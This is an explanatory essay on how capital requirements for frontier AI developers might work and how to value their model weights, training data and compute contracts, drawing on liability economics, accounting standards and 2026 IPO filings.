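# Valuing Model Weights, Training Data and Compute Commitments for AI Developers' Capital Requirements

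## Why an AI developer's capital would depend on what its assets are worth

A capital requirement sets the least capital a firm must hold. Capital is what the firm owns minus what it owes, as a regulator counts it, and it absorbs losses before creditors or victims go unpaid. Governments have long applied such requirements to banks and insurers. The argument for extending them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, is that an accident with such a model could cost more than its developer can pay. But a developer's main assets are model weights (the numbers learned in training that make a model work), training data and long-term contracts for computing capacity. None of these has a reliable market price, so it is hard to say how much capital a developer has.

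Developer D, an invented company, has $40 billion in cash, chips worth $10 billion, and training data recorded in its accounts at $1 billion. Its model weights are recorded at zero because D treated the cost of training as an expense in the year it spent the money. D owes lenders $20 billion. Its assets therefore total $51 billion, and subtracting the debt leaves capital of $31 billion.

### Capital, cash and market value

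A firm can have enough cash to pay a judgment but too little capital to absorb it. Suppose a court orders D to pay $35 billion to the victims of an accident. D has the cash to pay at once, but paying leaves it with $16 billion of assets against $20 billion of debt, so its lenders stand to lose $4 billion. Conversely, a firm whose capital consists of things it cannot sell may fail to pay a judgment much smaller than its capital. Insurance differs from both cash and capital because it is another company's promise to pay, up to a limit and with exclusions.

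Market value is what investors would pay for the firm, based largely on the profits they expect, and it can move in the opposite direction from capital. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and that accounting rules record this increase as a loss for the company. Once the notes turn into shares, the liability disappears and book capital rises again, though no cash has moved.

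Any capital rule has two parts. The required amount is how much capital the firm must hold, as a fixed sum or as a percentage of something. The counting rule determines which assets enter the calculation and at what value. Debate tends to focus on the required amount, but changing the counting rule can have the same effect without being noticed. If a regulator valued D's chips at zero, D's capital would fall from $31 billion to $21 billion, leaving D in the same position as a $10 billion increase in the required amount would.

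### The judgment-proof problem

The main economic argument for making firms hold assets concerns people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies the term to anyone who cannot pay everything they owe, not only to the penniless. Its opening case is an injurer with $30,000 in assets who faces liability of $100,000 and therefore treats it as a liability of $30,000. Suppose the accident has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. The expected harm is $1,000, but the injurer expects to pay only $300. A precaution that halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by $500 and the injurer's expected payment by $150. If the precaution cost $300, it would benefit society, but an injurer who cared only about money would not buy it.

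Limited assets can also affect whether a firm takes up a risky activity at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it expects to pay no more than $100 million itself.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, put the argument in a form that makes its assumptions visible. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm, and y the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises

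x + p(x)h

while the injurer chooses the level that minimises

x + p(x) min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two quantities. When y is less than h the injurer takes too little care, and the lower y is, the less care the injurer takes.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out the parties with the least to lose, but it also keeps out some whose activity is worth more than its expected harm. Shavell's earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators willing to bear the $100,000. The best requirement in his model is therefore always below the full harm. If the regulator lowers the requirement slightly from the full harm, the newcomers have nearly correct incentives, so letting in the ones who should have stayed out does almost no damage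 and letting in the rest brings a real gain.

The model is about individuals, and its asset requirement works only by excluding people with too few assets, since those who meet it take no more care than before. The requirement may have a stronger effect on companies because they can raise money. Shavell points to a 1995 model by Pitchford in which owners respond to an asset requirement by investing more in the firm, which then takes more care.

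Shavell's 2005 model assumes that the state can observe an injurer's assets, y, and that the injurer can hand over all of y to the victims. Both assumptions are reasonable for a motorist with savings in a bank, but they fit AI developers poorly. Much of a developer's y may consist of weights, data and contracts. The state cannot look up their value on a statement, and it is uncertain how much of that value could reach victims.

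### Could the frontier developers pay?

The judgment-proof problem matters only if plausible damages exceed what developers have. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested this with a liability of about $20 billion. He wished to stay neutral on how much harm an AI accident might do, so he used roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and companies that combine several policies can get coverage in the low tens of billions at most.

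Based on finances in mid-2025, Trout thought it extremely unlikely that paying $20 billion would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets of hundreds of billions. He thought it very plausible that the same sum would bankrupt startups such as Imbue, Mistral and Cohere, leaving victims only partly compensated. Anthropic was in a similar position, though it was the most likely of the startups to be able to raise more money if its investors did not panic. OpenAI probably lacked the cash too. It might have raised more, or its investors might have tried to sell their stakes, and a fire sale could then have forced it into bankruptcy. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and controlled Colossus, a large supercomputer whose chips were worth roughly $4 billion if xAI owned them.

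Trout's doubts about the startups were partly about their assets. The startups mostly had intangible assets, such as algorithms, brands and know-how, and the skill of their staff. Intangible assets are often hard to sell when a firm defaults, and may be worth nothing to anyone else. Staff can leave, which is easier in California because non-compete clauses are void there.

Trout's figures are now badly out of date for the leading firms. They put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, but *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports about $2 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts its cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion at the end of June, before the share sale. That is more than six times the damages Trout imagined,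 though Anthropic also has very large computing commitments. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a minor site. It has postponed its listing until 2027, so there is no prospectus to show how much of that money remains. xAI's Colossus now features in the prospectus of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its June share sale. Trout's conclusion probably still holds for small developers. His figures put Mistral's valuation at about $6 billion, less than a third of the damages he imagined.

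So the largest developers could very probably pay $20 billion. But that is a limit on the coverage insurers will sell, and the harm could be larger. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of the product liability these could bring. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If damages reached several hundred billion dollars, even Anthropic could run out of cash, and what victims received would depend on how much its other assets sold for.

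Trout also doubts that required funds would change developers' conduct. His gut feeling is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or $80 billion, in cash at all times, because the race for market share influences them more than the fear of a remote liability. Yet he reports that empirical studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. He is right that a $20 billion requirement would hardly constrain a company with $132 billion in hand. Even if he is also right about conduct, Shavell gives a separate reason for asset requirements, which is that they improve victims' chance of collecting. Only assets that can be turned into money serve that purpose.

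### Proposals and existing law

A concrete proposal for an AI capital rule appeared in July 2026. Its author, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, would have developers hold a reserve equal to a share of their token revenue, the income from selling model use by the token, a small unit of text. The share rises with the risk tier:

| Tier | Kind of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
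|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, with more than 80% of outputs formally verified | 1–3% |
| 2 | General, having passed standard evaluations and outside adversarial testing | 5–10% |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

The percentages are illustrative. The aim is to make opaque models expensive, so that developers have a financial reason to make them verifiable before selling them widely. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If all of it were token revenue from tier 3 models, the reserve would be between $6.6 billion and $11.6 billion, less than a tenth of its cash. Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a hazardous model that a developer keeps for its own use earns no revenue, so it would add nothing to the reserve.

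The proposal sets a required amount but does not settle what counts toward it. It switches between "capital" and "reserves", and describes banks as placing capital at the central bank. Money at a central bank is an asset, a form of cash, whereas capital is everything a firm owns minus everything it owes. The value of a developer's weights could decide whether it complies if the requirement can be met with capital in this ordinary sense, but does not matter if the reserve must be cash.

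A commenter objected that regulators make banks hold capital because bank lending exposes the economy directly to financial risk, whereas AI developers' work does not. The commenter also said that people who worry about AI safety mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. The author agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but he had focused on financial cost because it is tangible and within policymakers' control. He also considered fines like those utilities face, but preferred capital requirements because he expected that developers would not set money aside for fines in advance.

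The point about lending is weaker than it looks, because only some of the reasons for bank capital rules depend on banking. Shavell mentions two that do, which are that government deposit insurance can encourage risky loans when its price ignores risk, and that depositors cannot judge whether a bank will fail. Another reason is that one failure may cause others, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that widely deployed AI systems could easily pose systemic risks similar to those of large financial institutions. The judgment-proof problem arises whenever an injurer can do more harm than it can pay for, whether or not it lends. The commenter is right about extinction, since a capital rule can address only disasters that leave victims to compensate and courts to order payment.

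As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to impose a capital requirement on AI developers, and no bill proposing one has come to light. American lawmakers have concentrated on safety practices. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with frontier safety framework statutes in August and said Congress was weighing its own measures. The federal debate has also drawn on a model from finance. Lawfare traces this idea from an April proposal for a supervised self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, to a version under review in the White House. General company law does not supply a capital requirement either. Shavell observed in 1986 that state statutes typically set no minimum capital for forming a company, and gave Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, as an example.

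### One company, two verdicts

Suppose a regulator requires Developer D to hold $50 billion of capital. D has only $31 billion on its books, so it fails the requirement. Its managers object that the books leave out most of what makes the company valuable. They value the model weights at $60 billion and the training data at $8 billion.

| Developer D, $ billion | On the books | Managers' valuation |
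|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 40 |
| Chips | 10 | 10 |
| Training data | 1 | 8 |
| Model weights | 0 | 60 |
| Total assets | 51 | 118 |
| Debt | 20 | 20 |
| **Capital** | **31** | **98** |
| Required capital | 50 | 50 |
| Result | Short by 19 | Over by 48 |

Both columns show the same company, with the same cash, chips, debt and models, and differ only in valuation. Neither includes D's take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay at least $40 billion a year for computing capacity for five years, whether or not it uses the capacity.

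If a court awards $50 billion against D, the claims on the company, including the $20 billion it owes lenders, come to $70 billion. Cash and chips would cover $50 billion of that if the chips sold at their stated value. The weights and data would then have to sell for $20 billion for everyone to be paid, even before any claims from the computing contracts. Their combined book value is $1 billion, while D's managers value them at $68 billion.

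## What "value" can mean, and how each kind is estimated

The figures for Developer D's capital in its books and in its managers' valuation differ by $67 billion, but neither is necessarily wrong. "Value" can mean what an asset cost, what it will earn or what somebody would pay for it, and these amounts are often far apart.

### One factory, five values

Suppose a company built an aircraft wing factory five years ago for $105 million, which is the historical cost, and expected it to last fifteen years. Accountants spread the cost evenly over those fifteen years, so the books now show the remaining two-thirds, or $70 million.

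Replacement cost is what it would cost today to obtain something equally useful. For example, if a new factory would cost $120 million, an existing one that is worn and a little outdated might have a replacement cost of $65 million.

The exit price is what a willing buyer would pay for an asset in an orderly sale today. Accountants call it fair value, and the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* sets the international rules for measuring it. It can differ from the entry price, which is what the owner paid, and it doesn't depend on the owner's plans for the asset. If a typical buyer would pay $60 million, the exit price is $60 million.

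Value in use is the present value of the cash an asset will earn for its current owner. The IFRS Foundation uses it in a separate standard on impairment, the test of whether a company's books overstate an asset. Suppose the factory's owner supplies an aircraft maker next door under a contract that no buyer could take over, and this makes the factory worth $111 million to that owner. Valuers normally leave such owner-specific advantages out of a market value. *International Valuation Standards*, published by the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), gives examples such as tax benefits unique to one owner and an ability to exploit the asset that nobody else has.

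Forced-sale value is what the asset fetches when its owner must sell quickly. For this factory it might be $18 million.

| Kind of value | What it measures | The factory, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost, less depreciation | What the owner paid, minus the part already used up | 70 |
| Replacement cost, less wear and obsolescence | What an equally useful factory would cost now | 65 |
| Exit price | What a buyer would pay in an orderly sale | 60 |
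| Value in use | What the factory will earn for this owner | 111 |
| Forced-sale value | What a hurried sale would bring | 18 |

The $18 million comes from applying the resale ratio at a closed aerospace plant to the $65 million. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) followed the equipment of three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down after the Cold War. At one plant they could compare resale prices with what the company had originally paid, and the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, after allowing for its age. More specialised equipment lost more of its value. Forklifts sold at a discount of 42%, while profilers, the huge machines that cut sections of wing and fuselage, sold at a discount of 84%. One profiler in the paper cost $5 million new and sold for $2,500 at auction.

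For example, a wind tunnel from the same industry could produce winds of 270 miles per hour, but its new owner rented it to people such as bicycle helmet designers and architects. Most of them needed only low speeds, so the tunnel's most expensive feature, its high top speed, was worth nothing to them.

The pattern extends well beyond aerospace. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma collected estimates of assets' liquidation values from American bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, plant and equipment would bring 35% of its book value, assuming a sale that takes six months to a year.

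The evidence on intangible assets is more disputed, and it matters more here because weights and data are intangible. Kermani and Ma found that these assets recovered nearly as large a share of their book value as machinery did. *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) attributes this to accounting. Most companies, like Developer D, leave spending on intangibles they create themselves off their books, but the liquidation estimates can include what those intangibles would sell for. For the parent of American Airlines, Kermani and Ma's method gave a recovery rate of 421% on airport slots, gates and routes. Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of the missing spending and got 89%. Across industries, their correction cut the average rate from 25% to under 3%.

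The estimate of the missing spending is rough, since it counts 30% of selling and administrative costs as investment. But even a large error there would leave the average low, and the correction is right in principle. Under the original method, D's weights would have no recovery rate because their book value is zero. Averages can also hide large differences. In the airline's case, the rights that other airlines can use kept most of their value.

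### Three ways to estimate a value

Valuers have three main approaches. The market approach starts from the prices of similar assets. A valuer picks a unit of comparison, works out the price per unit in recent sales and adjusts for differences:

value = (price of comparable asset ÷ its size) × size of this asset × (1 + adjustment)

Suppose a rival's factory that can make 200 wings a year recently sold for $50 million. The factory in the example can make 300, but the valuer takes off 20% because its location is worse.

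$50 million ÷ 200 = $0.25 million per wing of yearly capacity

$0.25 million × 300 × (1 − 0.20) = $60 million

IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026), the draft of the next edition of its valuation standards, advises valuers to prefer several sales to one, recent sales to old ones, and completed sales between unrelated parties to offers. A single sale with a 20% adjustment is weak evidence by that standard.

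The income approach converts future cash into a present value. Its basic form is discounted cash flow, where C is the cash the asset yields in each year, n is the number of years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

A typical buyer, without the contract next door, might expect $10 million a year for the ten years the factory has left. At a discount rate of 10%:

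1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1¹⁰ = 6.145

$10 million × 6.145 = $61 million

The current owner expects $18 million a year, and the same calculation then gives $111 million. So discounted cash flow can produce either an exit price or a value in use, depending on whose forecast goes into it. A reader who sees only the result cannot tell which one it is.

Relief from royalty is a version of the income approach for intangible assets such as patents and brands. An owner does not have to pay anyone for a licence, so the valuer treats the fees it avoids as the asset's income:

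value = the sum, over each year t, of royalty rate × sales × (1 − tax rate) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Suppose the factory uses its owner's patented welding process to make goods that sell for $50 million a year, a licence would cost 4% of sales, and the tax rate is 25%.

$50 million × 0.04 × (1 − 0.25) = $1.5 million a year

$1.5 million × 6.145 = $9.2 million

Nobody pays the 4%, so the valuer has to infer it, usually from licences for comparable assets. If there are none, the figure is a guess. The $9.2 million is already part of the $111 million, because the patent helps the factory earn its cash. Adding the two would count the patent twice.

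The cost approach rests on the idea that a buyer will not pay more for an asset than it would cost to obtain an equivalent one, unless that would take too long. The valuer starts with replacement cost and subtracts losses from wear, from outdated design and from outside causes such as falling demand:

value = replacement cost − wear − outdated design − outside causes

The factory is five years into a fifteen-year life, so it has lost a third of its replacement cost to wear. The valuer estimates the other two losses at $10 million and $5 million.

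$120 million × 5/15 = $40 million

$120 million − $40 million − $10 million − $5 million = $65 million

Cost is more useful for estimating the most a buyer would pay than for predicting the actual price, because a company can spend $120 million on a factory that nobody else wants. IVSC recommends giving the cost approach significant weight when, among other cases, others could recreate the asset quickly and without legal obstacles. When the approaches give very different answers, IVSC tells valuers to find out why instead of averaging them. The three estimates of what a buyer would pay in this example, $60 million, $61 million and $65 million, are close only because the example's numbers were chosen that way.

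### How good is the evidence for a price?

IFRS 13 and its American counterpart, ASC 820, define fair value in the same words and rank the evidence behind it in three levels.

- Level 1 is a quoted price for an identical asset in an active market, such as the price of a listed share.
- Level 2 is other evidence that outsiders can observe, such as interest rates, the prices of similar assets, or prices in a market with little trading.
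- Level 3 is evidence that outsiders cannot observe, including the firm's own forecasts.

A valuation takes the level of its weakest significant input. The sale of the rival's factory is Level 2 evidence, but the 20% adjustment is the valuer's own judgement and changes the result by $15 million, so the $60 million valuation is Level 3.

A Level 3 asset can still be valuable, and IFRS 13 limits how the firm may estimate its value. The firm may start from its own data, but must adjust them if reasonably available information shows that other buyers would assume something different. It must also allow for risk if buyers would. It need not search exhaustively for buyers' assumptions, and there may be little to find for an asset that nobody trades, so honest estimates can differ widely. If buyers wanted a 20% return on the factory instead of 10%, its value would fall from $61 million to $42 million.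 If they also expected it to last five years instead of ten, its value would be $30 million.

Published accounts give outsiders only limited help in checking a valuation. A company that regularly reports an asset at a Level 3 fair value must disclose its main assumptions and describe how it arrived at the figure. For financial assets, it must also calculate how other reasonable assumptions would change the figure, if the change would be significant. For a factory or any other non-financial asset, IFRS 13 requires only a written description of how sensitive the figure is. A regulator relying on the accounts might therefore learn that a higher discount rate would lower the value, but not by how much.

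AASB's *Measuring recoverable amount*, the Australian text of the impairment rules, allows a company to use value in use instead of an asset's selling price when it has no basis for a reliable estimate of that price. The accounts may then reflect only the company's own view of the asset's value, with no market price to check it against.

Even a Level 1 price can overstate what a seller would receive. Fair value excludes the costs of selling. It also isn't adjusted for the size of the holding, so a company with a large block of shares multiplies the quoted price by the number it owns, even if selling them all would push the price down. Companies value an asset that works best alongside others as if the buyer already had the others. These conventions make companies' accounts easier to compare, but each can make fair value too high for a regulator who wants to know what victims would be paid.

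### Should a capital rule count only forced-sale value?

There is a simple argument that regulators should count only what an asset would fetch in a forced sale. Capital exists to pay claims in a crisis, and an asset helps with that only if its owner can sell it, borrow against it or get cash out of it at that moment. Its value in normal times is therefore the wrong number to use.

The argument rests on too narrow a view of what capital is for, because capital also absorbs losses while a company keeps operating. If the factory's owner loses $30 million on a bad contract, its capital falls by $30 million and it goes on making wings without having to sell anything. Kermani and Ma estimate that even the median company in Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it reorganises, is worth twice as much running as it is in liquidation. A rule that counted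 only forced-sale value would class some businesses as insolvent even though their creditors would recover more if the businesses stayed open.

This objection is weaker after an accident. A large judgment has to be paid in money, and a developer that has just caused a disaster may lose its customers or its permission to operate. In that case, it would also lose the earnings that made it worth more as an operating business than in liquidation.

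Forced-sale value also understates what the owner of a specialised asset stands to lose. Shavell's y stands for both what the injurer can lose and what the victims can collect, but for a specialised asset these amounts differ. An owner who had to surrender the factory would lose something worth $111 million to it, while the victims might receive $18 million. The owner's incentive to take care depends on the larger figure, and the victims' compensation depends on the smaller one. The case for forced-sale value therefore rests on compensation, and a regulator mainly interested in deterrence could reasonably count more than that.

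The argument's list of ways to raise cash also omits selling new shares. Investors who buy them are paying for future earnings, including earnings from assets that nobody would buy separately. Much lending works the same way. Kermani and Ma report that large firms and profitable firms borrow mainly against their cash flow, whereas the liquidation value of assets matters to the borrowing of small firms and firms that lose money. An unprofitable AI developer would therefore have less access to cash-flow loans just when it needed one. A regulator who gave credit for future share sales would be counting money that investors had not yet agreed to provide and might refuse to provide after an accident.

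Ramey and Shapiro found that aerospace companies paid more for the closed plants' equipment than outsiders did, but that finding them took time. One plant's cash-rich owner spent four months negotiating private sales, and two-thirds of the money from those sales came from other aerospace firms. Another plant's heavily indebted owner went straight to auction, where aerospace firms accounted for less than 5% of its sales. The plants seemed to have similar equipment, so Ramey and Shapiro attributed the difference to the owners' patience. For a capital rule, this means that the value of a firm's other assets depends partly on how much cash it has. A legal claim may leave more time to sell than a bank run does, since a trial and appeals can take years.

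Shleifer and Vishny (1992) argued in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, however, that when a company is in distress its competitors are probably struggling too, so its assets sell for less than they are worth in their best use. Kermani and Ma found that this effect is real but modest. When an industry's sales growth is ten percentage points higher, recovery rates rise by about 1.5 points, which is small compared with the 65% that plant and equipment loses on average. Most of that loss comes from how specialised the assets are and would occur in good years too. But these figures describe ordinary business cycles, and an accident that frightened buyers away from a whole technology could lower prices much more.

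A government might pay full price for a factory it considered vital to national defence. If a capital requirement relied on this, taxpayers would provide the money that the company was supposed to hold.

IVSC warns that nobody can realistically estimate a forced-sale price without knowing why the seller must sell and what limits it faces, including what will happen if it fails to sell in time. To use forced-sale value, the regulator would therefore have to specify the event, the deadline and the likely buyers, and the estimate would depend heavily on those choices. I still expect forced-sale value to be the better starting point for a rule meant to compensate victims, with the firm left to justify anything higher.

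### What to ask about each asset

IFRS 13 requires a company only to describe what buyers in general would be like, not to name one. To judge whether a buyer exists, a regulator should want names, or at least a list of organisations that could use the asset and would have the money to buy it after the event in question.

IVAS's *Valuation of Intangible Assets*, guidance from Singapore's institute of valuers, tells valuers to check whether ownership of an asset can be transferred and how strong the legal rights to it are. The obstacle to a transfer may be a law, a contract term or the cost of moving the asset, as with a profiler that weighs several tons.

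An asset may lose value when separated from the firm that owns it. Under IVAS, valuers consider how far an intangible asset depends on other assets, technologies or outside conditions, and whether to value it alone or as part of a group. The wing factory loses $51 million in value when separated from its owner's contract. Other assets may depend just as heavily on particular staff.

Finally, it matters who makes the estimate. The lenders, investors, lawyers and valuers whom IVAS consulted said that intangible assets take more professional judgement to value than tangible ones, so their valuations can vary more. When managers make those judgements and their company would otherwise miss its capital requirement, the regulator needs to know which assumptions they chose and how far the value would fall under less favourable ones.

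## Model weights

Model weights account for $60 billion of the $67 billion gap between Developer D's book capital and its managers' valuation of that capital. The weights are a file of numbers that D's staff could copy at almost no cost, and the copy would work exactly as well as the original. Unlike a factory, the same model could be used by any number of companies at once, so most of the file's value depends on D being the only one to hold it. Even as the only holder, D needs chips to run the model, staff to maintain it and customers to pay for it.

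### What would a buyer get?

If D sold only the weights file, the buyer would need many chips, engineers who can run the model cheaply, and customers willing to leave D's service. It would also have to trust that D had deleted its own copies, because D cannot prove that it has. If D kept a copy, two companies would be selling the same product, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of compute. A cautious buyer would therefore offer far less than D expects to earn from the model.

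If D instead sold the file along with the team that built it, the buyer would pay more, because the team knows where the model fails, how to serve it efficiently and how to train its successor. But D does not own its staff, who can resign the day after the sale, and much of the extra money would be for the next model.

If D sells the whole firm, the buyer gets the customers, brand, chips and contracts as well as the weights. This makes prices for whole firms the hardest to interpret as evidence of what the weights are worth, but they are much easier to find than prices for weights alone, since investors trade shares every day.

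### Why the books show zero

An American accounting standard, ASC 730, requires companies to treat research and development as an expense in the year they spend the money. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules, considered the benefits of research too uncertain to record as an asset. Equipment that has other uses is an exception, so D's books list its chips as assets, but not its training runs.

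Two other American standards let companies record some software as an asset. ASC 985-20 covers software that a company sells. The company must expense what it spends before the product is technologically feasible, which roughly means before it has a detailed design or a working version. It can record as an asset only what it spends between that point and the release. A model starts to work near the end of training, when the developer has already spent most of the money.

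ASC 350-40 covers software that a company runs itself, including software that customers use over the internet without taking a copy, as they do with most frontier models. The standard used to divide a project into stages and let companies capitalize the costs of the stage in which programmers write and test the code. FASB's amendment of September 2025, ASU 2025-06, removes the stages. A company will start capitalizing costs once its managers have committed the money and it is probable that the company will finish the software and use it as intended. That is not probable while the software relies on unproven features that coding and testing have yet to resolve, or while the company is still substantially changing what the software must do. A frontier training run will often fail this test because nobody knows exactly what the model can do until training ends, though a routine update to an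 existing model might pass.

FASB wrote these standards with conventional programs in mind, so companies also have to judge whether a file of learned numbers counts as software.

The international standard, IAS 38, is more generous on paper. A company must expense research, but it must record development costs as an asset once it can show all of the following:

- the project is technically feasible;
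- the company intends to finish it;
- the company is able to use or sell the result;
- the result will probably earn money;
- the company has the resources to finish;
- the company can measure the costs reliably.

Meeting these conditions would still not put $60 billion on D's books. IAS 38 requires a company to record an intangible asset initially at cost, bars it from adding back money it has already expensed, and lets it later revalue the asset to market value only if the asset has an active market.

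SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the one developer whose policy is set out in detail. It expenses research costs, including cloud computing and data services, as they arise, according to its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its June share sale. It also expensed all its software development costs from 2023 to 2025 because, it says, its products usually become technologically feasible only shortly before release. SpaceX must adopt ASU 2025-06 for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027 and expects no material effect.

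Anthropic appears to do much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and identifies research and development as the main source of its operating loss. Hindustan Times puts that loss at $693 million. If Anthropic had recorded a fifth of the $5.93 billion as an asset, it would have reported an operating profit of nearly $500 million, before any charge for writing the asset down. Its capital would also have been about $1.2 billion higher, with no change in its cash or its models.

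There is a good case for recording weights as an asset, which in accounting is roughly a resource that a company controls and expects to benefit from. D controls its weights, could license them, and earns a great deal of money from them. Valuation consultancies make this case, and they have an interest in it because they would be paid for the appraisals. But the treatment of acquisitions supports them. If another company bought D, accounting rules would require the buyer to record D's identifiable intangible assets at fair value. The recorded value of the same weights would rise from zero to perhaps tens of billions of dollars. This is persuasive evidence that weights are an asset, but it does not establish the amount, which the buyer's accountants would have to estimate from costs, earnings or other sales.

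### The falling cost of a replacement

A valuer using the cost approach would start with what D spent on training, which is hard to determine for a single model. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as running its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the company does not disclose how it divides capacity between training, research and serving customers. The $5.93 billion covers all of its models, including unsuccessful experiments.

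Historical cost is also a poor guide to what a successful model is worth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi, points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Customers' payments have covered much of its spending, so it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money on a business that the stock market values at more than a trillion dollars.

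The cost approach instead values a model at its replacement cost, which falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If training costs fall at the same rate, a model that cost $6 billion to train a year ago would cost about $460 million to match now and $36 million a year from now.

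Epoch AI's figure is an imperfect proxy because it measures the cost of running a model on test questions, not the cost of training one. Running costs fall when chips improve, when developers cut their prices and when smaller models catch up with larger ones, but only some of those changes make training cheaper. A smaller model may also owe its ability to a larger one that generated its training examples, and somebody had to pay for the larger one. The rate of decline also varies widely between tests. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a rate of 13-fold a year. A valuer could therefore justify very different replacement costs by choosing different tests.

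Replacement cost also leaves out the time needed to replace the weights, and in this market a delay of a few months can cost more than the training run. The cost approach therefore gives a low figure, and any value D's weights have above it comes from what D earns before its rivals catch up.

### How long do the earnings last?

Let C be the margin that the model earns in a year at today's rate, after the costs of serving customers. Suppose this margin shrinks steadily at a rate d, because better models arrive and customers move to them. After t years the model earns at a rate of

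C × e^(−dt)

Discounting at a rate r multiplies the earnings at time t by e^(−rt). The value of the weights is the sum of all these discounted earnings from now on:

V = ∫₀^∞ C e^(−dt) e^(−rt) dt = ∫₀^∞ C e^(−(r + d)t) dt

The integral of e^(−kt) from zero to infinity is 1/k, so

V = C / (r + d)

D's managers expect the current model to earn $60 billion a year, and use a discount rate of 0.10 and a decline rate of 0.90:

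V = $60 billion / (0.10 + 0.90) = $60 billion

If the decline rate were 1.90, the value would be

V = $60 billion / (0.10 + 1.90) = $30 billion

The decline rate can exceed 1 because the margin shrinks continuously, and each day's loss is a fraction of what remains. After a year, the model's margin is 41% of its starting level at a rate of 0.90 and 15% at 1.90. D's managers in effect value the weights at one year of today's margin, while at the less favourable rate they are worth six months of it.

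The discount rate matters much less than it did for the wing factory. Doubling it to 20% would only reduce the value of D's weights from $60 billion to about $55 billion. The value depends almost entirely on C and d.

C should include only what the weights earn. D could rent out the chips that serve its customers, so the managers must charge the model the market price of that computing, even if D pays less. Otherwise they would count D's savings on computing as part of the weights' value, and might count them again when they value the chips or the contracts. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so its recorded serving cost could differ considerably from today's market price.

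The choice of which costs to subtract is also debatable. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, but 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. D's managers also attribute the whole margin to the weights. If a third of the $60 billion came from D's brand and customer relationships, the weights would be worth $40 billion at the managers' decline rate.

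The best evidence on d is how fast Anthropic's revenue moves to new models. Models released in the previous six months made more than 80% of its revenue in the September quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). The news site The Tech Portal gives that quarter's revenue as $16.96 billion, so older models earned less than $3.4 billion. In the March quarter, Anthropic's total revenue was about $4.7 billion, all from models that were more than six months old by the end of September. Those models' revenue therefore fell by at least 28% in half a year, which means d was at least 0.65.

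That rate looks mild because Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast. The older models' share of its revenue fell from 100% to less than 20%, which is a decline rate of 3.2. Over the same six months, total revenue grew 3.6-fold, a growth rate of about 2.6, and

d = rate of share loss − rate of growth = 3.2 − 2.6 ≈ 0.65

If growth slows and customers keep switching at the same speed, d rises. Growth slowed to 47% in the September quarter, which gives a growth rate of about 1.5 and a d of about 1.7. If sales stopped growing, d would be 3.2. These estimates are rough because they use revenue rather than margin and describe one company over a few unusual months, but they are the only ones here that come from actual sales.

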